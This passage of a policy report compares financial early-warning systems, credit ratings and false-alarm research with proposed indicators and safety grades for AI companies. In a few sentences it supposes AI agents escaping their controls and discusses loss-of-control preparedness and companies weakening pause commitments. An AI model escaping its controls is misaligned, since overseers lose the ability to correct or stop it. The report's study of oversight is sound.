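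These results are compatible with Rose and Spiegel's. The historical studies examine whether a crisis is becoming more likely in a country over several years, while Rose and Spiegel examine how badly one worldwide crisis hurt each country. Their 2009 model also left out contagion, the spread of damage from one country to another. A cautious country could still suffer badly if its customers abroad stopped buying its exports. Credit growth thus seems to be a useful sign of rising danger, but a poor guide to when a crisis will happen or to all the countries it will hurt.

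A 40% risk would justify precautions, but most warnings at that level would be false alarms. Officials who approve an expensive response would therefore face the same career risk that made the aid officials in Bailey's account hesitate over Somalia.

According to the Basel Committee, Borio and Lowe showed in 2002 that the credit-to-GDP gap could help predict banking crises. The American gap averaged more than 7 points in each of the five years before the 2008 crisis. Yet the International Monetary Fund, which monitors the world economy, gave few clear warnings.

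The Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators, quoted in Common Dreams' *Some Market Discipline for Economists* (2011), blamed the Fund's shortcomings on "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture", inadequate methods and a general belief that a major crisis was unlikely in large rich economies. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* adds that the Fund stressed the danger of global trade imbalances but remained optimistic even after the crisis began.

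The evaluators also criticised the Fund's internal governance, including weak incentives for staff to voice dissent. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's managing director, accepted the main criticism. He called it a "humbling fact" that the Fund had not warned early or pointedly enough, according to Institutional Investor's *Financial crisis post mortem*.

Better data alone would probably not have solved these problems. IMF economists already had figures on credit and house prices, but they shared a theory in which those figures were not alarming. A single maintainer of an AI indicator could make the same mistake, especially if its staff came from the companies it measured. Publishing the underlying data would at least let outsiders reach a different conclusion.

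### Warnings that start a run

In 2008, the G20, a group of large economies, asked for a more systematic search for dangers. The IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, now carry out an Early Warning Exercise twice a year. The exercise examines unlikely events that would do great damage (IMF, *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)*, 2023). It is meant to help prevent crises and limit their harm, and does not try to predict their timing (IMF, 2010).

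Officials present much of the exercise to finance ministers and central bank governors in private. The IMF also does not publish the results of its internal country-risk models, which a separate IMF technical note calls "market sensitive". Investors might sell a country's bonds in response to a warning and so cause the crisis it described.

A bank run shows how this can happen. A hypothetical bank owes depositors €100 million and has €20 million in cash and €80 million in loans. Borrowers will repay the loans in full next year, but selling them today would raise only half their value. If depositors withdraw €20 million, the bank pays them in cash and can still repay everyone else. If they withdraw €40 million, it has to sell €40 million of loans at half price to raise the other €20 million. That leaves €40 million of loans to cover €60 million of deposits, so those who waited get back only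 67% of their money.

Anyone who expects others to withdraw €40 million should therefore withdraw too. A public warning about the bank gives every depositor, even one who thinks the bank is sound, reason to expect withdrawals. Common knowledge helps the companies in the two-company game slow down together, but here it helps produce a bank run that destroys the depositors' own bank.

Britain had such a run in September 2007. The BBC reported that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and queues formed outside its branches the next morning. The bank was indeed having difficulty borrowing, but the publicity made its problems worse. The run ended after the government guaranteed deposits.

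Publishing bad news about banks can also restore confidence. In May 2009, American regulators announced how each of the 19 largest banks would fare in a severe recession. Ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. There was no run, partly because the government had promised to supply capital that investors would not, and partly because people no longer had to guess which banks were weak.

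European regulators published stress test results for 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. The two largest Irish banks passed, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue. The tests had been too easy for a pass to be good evidence that a bank was safe.

Sharing risk indicators openly is safest when the natural response to a warning reduces the danger, or when an authority can contain a panic. Banks that raise capital after a warning about credit growth make a crisis less harmful, whereas depositors who withdraw their money from a weak bank make its failure more likely. It also helps if the warning comes early and describes a general weakness, so that nobody has a reason to withdraw money from a particular bank.

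Most responses to an AI warning would be more like raising capital. If a published indicator showed that agents were escaping their controls more often, customers could withdraw permissions and companies could pause deployments, which would reduce the risk. But a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it, and news that one company was close to a decisive lead could make its rivals rush. A maintainer could publish the number of escapes immediately and withhold the technique until companies had fixed the flaw.

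Because the Early Warning Exercise is confidential, outsiders cannot check how often it has been right or whether ministers acted on it, and its warnings create no common knowledge among the banks and investors who might respond. *Strengthening the early warning exercise* argues that the exercise has not reached its potential, partly because the IMF and the Financial Stability Board have not worked together as fully as they could. The IMF's *Staff Response to the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2011) defended frank discussion "at least in private" when frankness in public was impossible. Private discussion is better than silence, but it leaves the public relying on the candour of the people who failed to warn them in 2008.

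### Reciprocity between regulators

A country that raises its capital buffer alone may put its own banks at a disadvantage. Suppose Sweden requires only Swedish banks to hold a 2% buffer against loans to Swedish borrowers. Danish banks could then lend more cheaply in Sweden, take customers from Swedish banks and keep the credit boom going. If every country feared this, none would want to raise its buffer first.

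Under the Basel Committee's reciprocity rule, national authorities apply each other's capital buffers. For example, Sweden sets the buffer rate for lending in Sweden and informs other authorities. Denmark then requires Danish banks to hold the same buffer against their Swedish loans. It may require a larger buffer, but not a smaller one.

Each bank's buffer is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by its exposure to each. If a bank has 60% of its exposure in a country with a 2% buffer, 30% where the buffer is 1% and 10% where it is zero, its own requirement is

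0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 0% = 1.5%.

If this system had existed before 2008, German banks with loans in the United States would have faced an American buffer on those loans, even though the German guide was zero. That buffer would have covered only part of the banks' risk.

The countercyclical capital buffer does not need a global regulator. The Basel Committee has no power to enforce its standards, and under its guidance, reciprocity transfers no power between countries. Each authority enforces the buffer on the banks it supervises. The Bank for International Settlements publishes current and announced rates, so banks and foreign authorities know which rate applies in each country.

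Reciprocity works by changing what each side can gain. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-company game, a company earned more by continuing alone than by joining the slowdown. But a foreign bank gains little by avoiding Sweden's buffer if its own regulator imposes the same one. Its home country also benefits, because the country's banks become safer.

But the system coordinates only authorities that can already compel banks in their own countries. ESRB (2014), a recommendation from the European Union's financial risk board, records that a directive brought the Basel guidance into EU law. Even under that law, regulators must consider the indicators but may reach their own decision, which ECB (2019) calls "guided discretion". Countries must match each other's rates only up to 2.5%, so a country that sees a larger danger can only ask others to match its higher rate.

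Governments could use the same principle for AI. One country could restrict the use of agents whose breakout rate passed a threshold, and other countries could apply that restriction to their own developers operating in that country. Each country would first need a regulator with power over its developers, which US law does not yet provide.

### The warning about AI borrowing

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England warned about the debt behind the AI boom. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's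 *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

None of these figures has a threshold attached, so the warning did not require anyone to act. On the same day, the Bank proposed lower capital requirements. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the reduction for major British banks at about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets in normal times, or £500 million for a bank with £100 billion of such assets. The countercyclical buffer stayed at 2%.

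In a letter to the Bank's governor dated 28 October, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), HM Treasury had asked the committee responsible for financial stability to deliver its capital reforms as quickly as possible. The Treasury also expected further proposals on overlapping requirements for domestic lending, and the November package included them.

The two announcements conflict less than they first appear to. The capital review had begun before the latest warning and concerned long-term requirements. The committee considered British banks well capitalised, as Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports, and said much deeper cuts would risk instability. Much AI borrowing also takes place in bond markets and private funds, which bank capital rules do not directly control. Still, the Bank proposed easing a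 safeguard while warning that several dangers could strike at once, and after the government had asked for growth.

It is too early to know whether the warning changed investors' behaviour. AI shares had fallen sharply earlier in November, so any later caution might be due more to those losses than to the Bank's warning. The warning was relatively safe to publish because it named no bank that depositors might rush to leave.

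The same report cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, and treats AI as a growing source of cyber risk to the financial system. The Bank can require the banks it supervises to prepare for an attack or a supplier's failure, but it cannot order an AI company to disconnect its agents.

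## Credit ratings and safety grades

A credit rating is a private company's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, express it as a letter grade. On S&P's scale, AAA is the safest grade and D means the borrower has defaulted. Investors call bonds rated BBB− or higher "investment grade" and the rest "junk". The grades rank borrowers by risk, so AAA bonds should default less often than BBB bonds, but the agencies do not promise a particular default rate or advise anyone to buy.

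Millions of lenders who answer to no common authority use credit ratings to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The ratings had no legal force for their first two decades.

### Grades before there were rules

John Moody published the first letter grades for company bonds in April 1909, in a book about American railroads. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) used the book's publication to test what effect a grade could have without legal force. They compared bonds that Moody had graded worse than their market prices implied with bonds that had the same grade but whose prices had not implied a better one. Yields in the first group rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points relative to the second. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, and it rises when investors see more risk. A railroad that borrowed $10 million at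 the higher yield would have paid $14,000 to $26,000 more a year.

Moody had almost no secret information. Bernstein and colleagues could reproduce most of the grades from published manuals, some of which Moody had sold for years. They think the letter grades mattered because they were simple. Within months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds with the same grade and recommending trades based on the differences in yield. Railroads with prominent bankers on their boards saw little change, probably because investors already trusted them. Bernstein and colleagues report that agencies rated 98% of American corporate debt by 1928.

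Regulators then adopted the grades. In 1936, American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and it drew up a list of agencies whose ratings counted. Similar rules later covered insurers, pension funds and money market funds. As a result, a fund manager might have to sell a downgraded bond even if they thought the downgrade was wrong.

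A change to the SEC's list shows how much the rules added. In February 2003, the SEC listed a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) of Canada. DBRS already published its ratings, so investors learned nothing new about any borrower. Yet Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that yields moved toward the levels implied by the DBRS grades. A DBRS rating one notch higher, such as BBB+ instead of BBB, lowered a company's borrowing cost by 39 basis points.

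The legal status of one notch thus had a larger effect than an unwelcome surprise from Moody in 1909. Both effects seem real, but the comparison is loose because the two studies cover different companies in different centuries, and one measures a surprise while the other measures a notch. Agencies first gained influence through their reputation, and regulators then made their grades compulsory for many of the largest lenders.

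### Who pays for the rating

Investors originally paid for Moody's book of bond grades. But buyers could easily share the grades with people who hadn't paid, and by about 1970 photocopiers had made this even easier. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. An issuer that dislikes its grade can go to another agency, so an agency that charges issuers has a reason to grade generously.

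*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to test whether charging issuers raised ratings. It compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered yields by roughly 10 basis points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

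*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Companies may share more financial information with an agency they have hired, so some of the higher grades could have been correct. But better information alone doesn't easily explain why grades rose only for the clients with the strongest incentives.

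The pressure to please clients also seems to depend on who owns the agency. Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) found that Moody's ratings became more favourable than S&P's after the listing, especially for clients with whom Moody's had a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that these higher ratings predicted defaults better.

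Competition may not discipline a generous agency, because issuers also choose its competitors. Fitch grew from about a tenth of ratings in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later, and its share differed between industries. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded. Where Fitch's share rose, both agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) objected that the industries where Fitch grew already differed in other ways. They found no such effect after accounting for those differences, so it is uncertain whether competition makes ratings worse.

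A competitor paid by investors appears to have had the opposite effect. In 2014, Han Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors, began to cover it. After coverage began, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the company's credit risk, and investors learned more from its upgrades and downgrades. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. It may have chosen those that investors were already watching closely, and that attention alone could have made S&P more careful.

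Investors do not trust every generous rating. Badoer, Demiroglu and James report in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that some companies whose issuer-paid rating is more favourable than their investor-paid one borrow from lenders such as banks instead of selling bonds to the public.

AI companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors, as bond issuers hire their own rating agencies. The studies of rating agencies suggest that a second assessor that the companies neither choose nor pay would help keep those auditors honest.

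### How issuers gamed mortgage ratings

Before 2008, banks bought thousands of home loans at a time and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each pool of loans into layers called tranches, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. If a $100 million pool had $20 million of junior layers, the senior $80 million lost nothing until losses passed $20 million. The size of this cushion largely determined whether the senior layer received an AAA grade. Investors accepted lower interest on AAA bonds, so a bank made more money if it got the grade with a smaller cushion.

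Because the rating agencies had made their models available, a bank could run a proposed deal through the software repeatedly and adjust it until it only just qualified for the rating it wanted. It could also look for loans whose risk the model understated. For example, if a model used only the borrowers' average credit score, a pool where everyone scored 660 would get the same result as one where half scored 780 and half scored 540, although the second would probably have many more defaults.

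The bank could then ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most lenient, a practice known as rating shopping. This biases ratings upward even if every agency is honest. Suppose a $100 million deal needs a cushion of 20%, and three agencies estimate 17%, 20% and 23%. The estimates are right on average, but the bank hires the first agency and sells $83 million of AAA bonds when only $80 million should be rated AAA.

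Agencies also departed from their own models. In 2012, Griffin and Tang reported on 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts, often including tranches of mortgage deals. A leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA layer than its main model supported. These adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA layer, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

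The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year and cut 73% of them to junk.

Gaming does not explain all of these failures. The models relied on data from decades in which American house prices had never fallen sharply nationwide, so even an agency with no conflict of interest could have been badly wrong. But gaming makes honest errors more damaging, since issuers have a reason to build as many deals as they can around any mistake that favours them. Publishing the formula for an AI indicator would give AI developers the same reason to look for mistakes they could exploit.

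As White recounts in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, the American government did not sue S&P for fraud over its 2004 to 2007 mortgage ratings until February 2013. S&P settled in 2015 for nearly $1.4 billion.

### Why company ratings did better

The agencies have a much better record with ordinary companies. W. Braddock Hickman's 1958 study of American corporate bonds covered 1900 to 1943, including the Great Depression. About 6% of the bonds in the top grade defaulted, compared with more than 40% in the lowest grades. In S&P's records since 1981, roughly 2% of investment-grade companies have defaulted within ten years, compared with roughly 20% of lower-rated companies.

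Rating agencies had seen many companies default and could learn from their mistakes. A railroad also could not quickly change its business to suit a rating model, whereas a bank could easily swap the loans in a pool.

Ratings can rank borrowers well and still warn of trouble too late. The agencies kept Enron, an American energy company, at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. They are slow partly by choice, because they try to look past temporary ups and downs and avoid changes they would soon have to reverse. This suits a pension fund that will hold a bond for twenty years, but not an investor deciding whether to sell this week.

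### When one downgrade forces many to act

Suppose a hundred funds may hold only investment-grade bonds. They can keep a bond that is cut from BBB to BBB−, but if it is cut one more notch to BB+, they must all sell at once, even though the borrower's risk has changed by about the same amount. This is called a cliff effect, and the rush to sell can push the price lower than the risk justifies and make it harder for the borrower to raise money. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad found evidence of this in a 2011 study of American insurers. The insurers under most pressure from capital rules were the most likely to sell bonds that had fallen below investment grade, and the prices of those bonds dropped and later recovered.

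Private contracts can also turn a downgrade into a sudden demand for cash. The insurer AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. Many of its contracts required it to hand over cash as a guarantee if its own rating fell. On 15 September 2008, all three large agencies downgraded AIG. It had to find about $32 billion over the next 15 days, partly because of the downgrades and partly because the securities were losing value. It did not have the money, and on 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

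AIG was in danger, but the downgrade hastened the collapse it warned of, much as news of Northern Rock's difficulties did. The downgrade also led every counterparty to demand protection on the same day, which is the kind of simultaneous response that advocates of shared indicators hope for.

A letter grade for AI safety could create a cliff too. If every hospital and power company had agreed to disconnect an AI company's agents when its grade fell from C to D, one committee's decision could interrupt many services overnight. Knowing this, the committee might hesitate to give the D. Customers could reduce the problem by withdrawing permissions in stages as a score worsened. Advance notice also helps. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) found that S&P discloses financial thresholds in 75% of its rating reports, so investors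 and companies can see a possible rating change coming.

In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules so that lenders would judge risk for themselves. Many private contracts and funds still refer to the ratings.

### Grades for AI companies

No law or large investment fund relies on the published safety grades of AI companies, so the grades are closer to Moody's book in 1909. The best known come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection.

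FLI's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. FLI converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each area, and averaged the six areas to get an overall score. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so companies cannot aim at a known formula the way mortgage issuers did. Outsiders cannot reproduce the result because FLI keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

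SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk management, grades only what companies promise in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how it scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each policy received a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

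| Company | Overall grade and score, Future of Life Institute | Safety policy score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | not scored |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not scored |

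Both assessments found companies poorly prepared for a loss of control. FLI gave its lowest grades for what it calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The highest grade there was D+, and six companies failed. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 6% for companies' planned safeguards against loss of control, and most of the plans they read described research still to be done.

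The assessors agree on who leads but disagree about the companies ranked below. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI put Meta well behind. A third project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project counts, since SaferAI ignores a company's research and its reports on individual models. These differences in method are reasonable, but they let a company advertise its most favorable grade without having to pay for it, as a bond issuer pays for its rating.

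None of the scores measures how likely a company's models are to cause harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the grades do not certify how safely a model works in practice. Credit agencies can check their grades against defaults, but no one has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Both projects depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without an accompanying safety report, although it had committed in its policy to sharing evaluation results.

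The assessors also have interests. SaferAI helped to write the safety policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and then gave it third place. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. FLI does not sell its grades, but one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, against building superintelligence for now. A company that honestly disagreed with the statement would lose credit for safety.

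### Has a grade changed what a company does?

Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment can encourage improvement, because companies care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. Research on other industries gives this argument some support. In 2010, Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred companies that had received environmental ratings. Those with poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none, particularly in heavily regulated industries.

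In AI, grading has most clearly affected disclosure. Researchers at Stanford University published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, and companies averaged 37 out of 100. For the next edition, the researchers invited companies to submit information, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished material on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators each. The average score rose to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had changed many of the questions. Grading evidently led companies to publish more for a time, but publishing information is easier for a company than delaying a model.

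FLI's Index has no equally clear success. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic had a C and Meta an F, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026, Anthropic had a C+ and Meta a D+, but FLI had changed some of its indicators and experts. Meta and several rivals had also published fuller safety policies while American and European legal deadlines approached.

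Whistleblowing policies are a more specific test, because FLI had asked companies to publish them. In July 2025 only OpenAI had done so, and a year later Anthropic had too. But whistleblower groups had campaigned for the same thing, and California's new law required large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, so nobody can tell how much the grade contributed.

But the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, which was to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that voluntary safeguards have begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic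 kept its overall C+ and still had the highest grade for its safety policy. The retreat may have lowered its score and improvements elsewhere may have made up the difference, but an investor or customer who looked only at the overall letter grade would have seen no change.

A poor grade can also lead a company to stop cooperating. xAI did not return FLI's survey in 2026, for the first time since the Index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. FLI does not give xAI's reason.

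The main difference from 1909 is that Moody's readers were protecting their own money. An investor who ignored a bad grade might lose the price of the bond, so grades quickly affected what railroads paid to borrow. A business that buys an AI model bears a tiny share of the harm if people lose control of a later model, and it may care more about price and performance than about its safety grade.

Legal penalties could give companies a stronger reason to care about their safety policies, but they might also make those policies vaguer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety policy. A company that writes that it "may consider" pausing, instead of promising to pause at a precise threshold, loses a few points on SaferAI's score but is much harder to fine.

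## False alarms and how people respond to them

As with financial crises, most warnings of a rare danger are false, even when the indicator is good. Suppose a danger is present in 1 week out of 100, and an indicator gives an alarm in 90% of dangerous weeks and 5% of safe ones. Over 10,000 weeks, it would give 90 true alarms in the 100 dangerous weeks and 495 false alarms in the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be true. Its noise-to-signal ratio, a measure economists use for crisis indicators, would still be an excellent 0.06.

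If *b* is the share of weeks that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous weeks with an alarm and *f* the share of safe weeks with one, the chance that an alarm is true is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A maintainer can raise this figure by setting a higher threshold or by waiting for a second indicator to agree. The table compares the two methods, assuming that the higher threshold catches 60% of dangerous weeks and gives false alarms in 0.5% of safe ones.

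| In 10,000 weekly readings | Dangerous weeks caught | Dangerous weeks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Higher threshold | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| Two indicators at the low threshold | 81 | 19 | 25 | 77% |

The pair of indicators does best here because the calculation assumes their errors are unrelated. If both relied on the same monitoring software, they would often be wrong together, and the gain would be smaller.

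An alarm with a 15% chance of being true can still be worth acting on if the loss it could prevent is more than about 6.5 times the loss from responding. But people may stop responding. If they act on every alarm at the higher threshold, they are protected in 60 dangerous weeks. At the lower threshold, they are protected in more than 60 only if they act on at least two-thirds of the alarms.

### Tornado warnings

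In the United States, the National Weather Service issues tornado warnings and each household decides whether to take shelter. About three in four are false alarms, meaning that nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in force.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used records from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill more people where recent warnings have been less reliable. Sutter and Simmons (2010) explain the method in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, using almost 21,000 tornadoes from the same years. For each tornado, they calculated the share of the state's tornado warnings in the previous 12 months that were false alarms. Their statistical model also accounted for the tornado's strength, the time of day, the season, any warning issued for it and local conditions such as the number of mobile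 homes.

In the 2009 study, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. In the 2010 analysis, an increase of one standard deviation, about 12 percentage points, was associated with 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. In *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, Simmons reports that the pair tried six definitions of the false-alarm rate and found a statistically significant effect with each.

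The result has two weaknesses. Half of all the deaths came from 41 tornadoes, so a few disasters strongly affect the estimates. The economists also had no record of who took shelter, so they inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about how they had responded. Where a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet people did not seem to know how often their local warnings were false. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual rate in most areas was above 50%.

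Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. They surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states and matched each person's answers to the false-alarm rate in their county. Neither that rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. On average, respondents put the false-alarm rate at 39 out of 100, while the actual rate in their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, and 44% said they would be more critical.

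Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered and were willing to say, sometimes long after the event, and their estimates don't rule out a small drop in sheltering. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so they had no accurate warnings to compare with the false ones.

Geography also complicates all of these studies, because a place with many false alarms may also have poorer housing or a different kind of storm. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this problem with an online experiment in Britain. Participants decided over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather, and the researchers randomly gave some of them forecasts prone to false alarms. Those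 participants later paid less for protection when warned, but the effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast. People who had experienced missed alarms paid more, with or without a warning.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a small cry-wolf effect. Such an effect would be easy to miss in a survey but could still lead to deaths when many people face the same storm.

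Some people who seem to ignore a warning have nowhere safe to go. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to shelter. Eleven of the 16 people killed were in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. Interviews with survivors can't show what the people who died were thinking, but the lack of shelters was clearly an obstacle. A hospital that depends on an AI agent and has no manual alternative would be in a similar position if it were warned to disconnect the agent.

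Forecasters have since tried a higher threshold. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the result as fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover, with no change in forecasting skill. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his 2009 study with Sutter found that the harm from false alarms about equaled the benefit of earlier warning, so trading one for the other would not reduce casualties.

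Better instruments can reduce both missed events and false alarms. According to Sutter and Simmons, after the Weather Service installed Doppler radar in the 1990s, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, while false alarms fell from 79% to 76% of warnings. In 2007, the service began issuing warnings for the area near the storm instead of whole counties, which cut the area under warning by 70 to 75% in tests. An AI indicator that identified the affected model and type of task would similarly spare most customers an unnecessary response.

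### Alarm fatigue in war and in hospitals

People can also tire of accurate alarms. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023), Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. At first, people moved quickly when an alert sounded, but by the summer they moved much less.

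The researchers tested several other explanations for the decline in response. If people had switched to underground shelters, their phones would have dropped in altitude, but this movement also declined. The decline was almost the same among people who stayed at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert, so they could not have been sheltering there. Differences in the accuracy of local alerts did not explain it either. Response was weakest where people had recently spent the most time under alerts, which suggests that the burden of responding matters as well as the share of false alarms.

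Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that responses to the alerts prevented 35 to 45% of potential civilian casualties. If people had kept responding as they did at the start, 8 to 15% of the casualties in later months might have been avoided.

Nurses face far more alarms than Ukrainian civilians did. In 2013, Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. Over 31 days, 461 patients' monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Each bed had 187 audible alarms per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Many other hospital alarms are correct but need no action, such as when a patient's heart rate passes a limit for a few seconds. In a 2016 review of studies from different kinds of wards, Paine and colleagues found that the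 share of alarms needing action ranged from less than 1% to 36%.

Missed alarms can be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher. Alarm fatigue was only one cause. Staff had sometimes switched an alarm off, set it wrongly or been too far away to hear it.

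Bonafide and colleagues used video to study 36 nurses at a children's hospital in 2015. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more unnecessary alarms from that patient's monitor in the previous two hours. This could be alarm fatigue, or nurses may have correctly judged that a particular monitor was unreliable.

Hospitals can remove most alarms. Boston Medical Center changed the limits on its heart monitors, silenced minor warnings and gave the remaining important ones an urgent sound. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms on one ward fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and that staff were more satisfied with the noise level. The study only compared one ward before and after the changes, so it is weak evidence about patient safety. Paine and colleagues considered such measures promising but unproven.

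Ranking alarms by severity may also help. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals whose computers warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. One hospital displayed all warnings alike, and the other sorted them into three levels. Doctors accepted 29% of the middle-level warnings at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the ranked system did not let doctors override those. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways that affected the results.

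### The American terrorism alert

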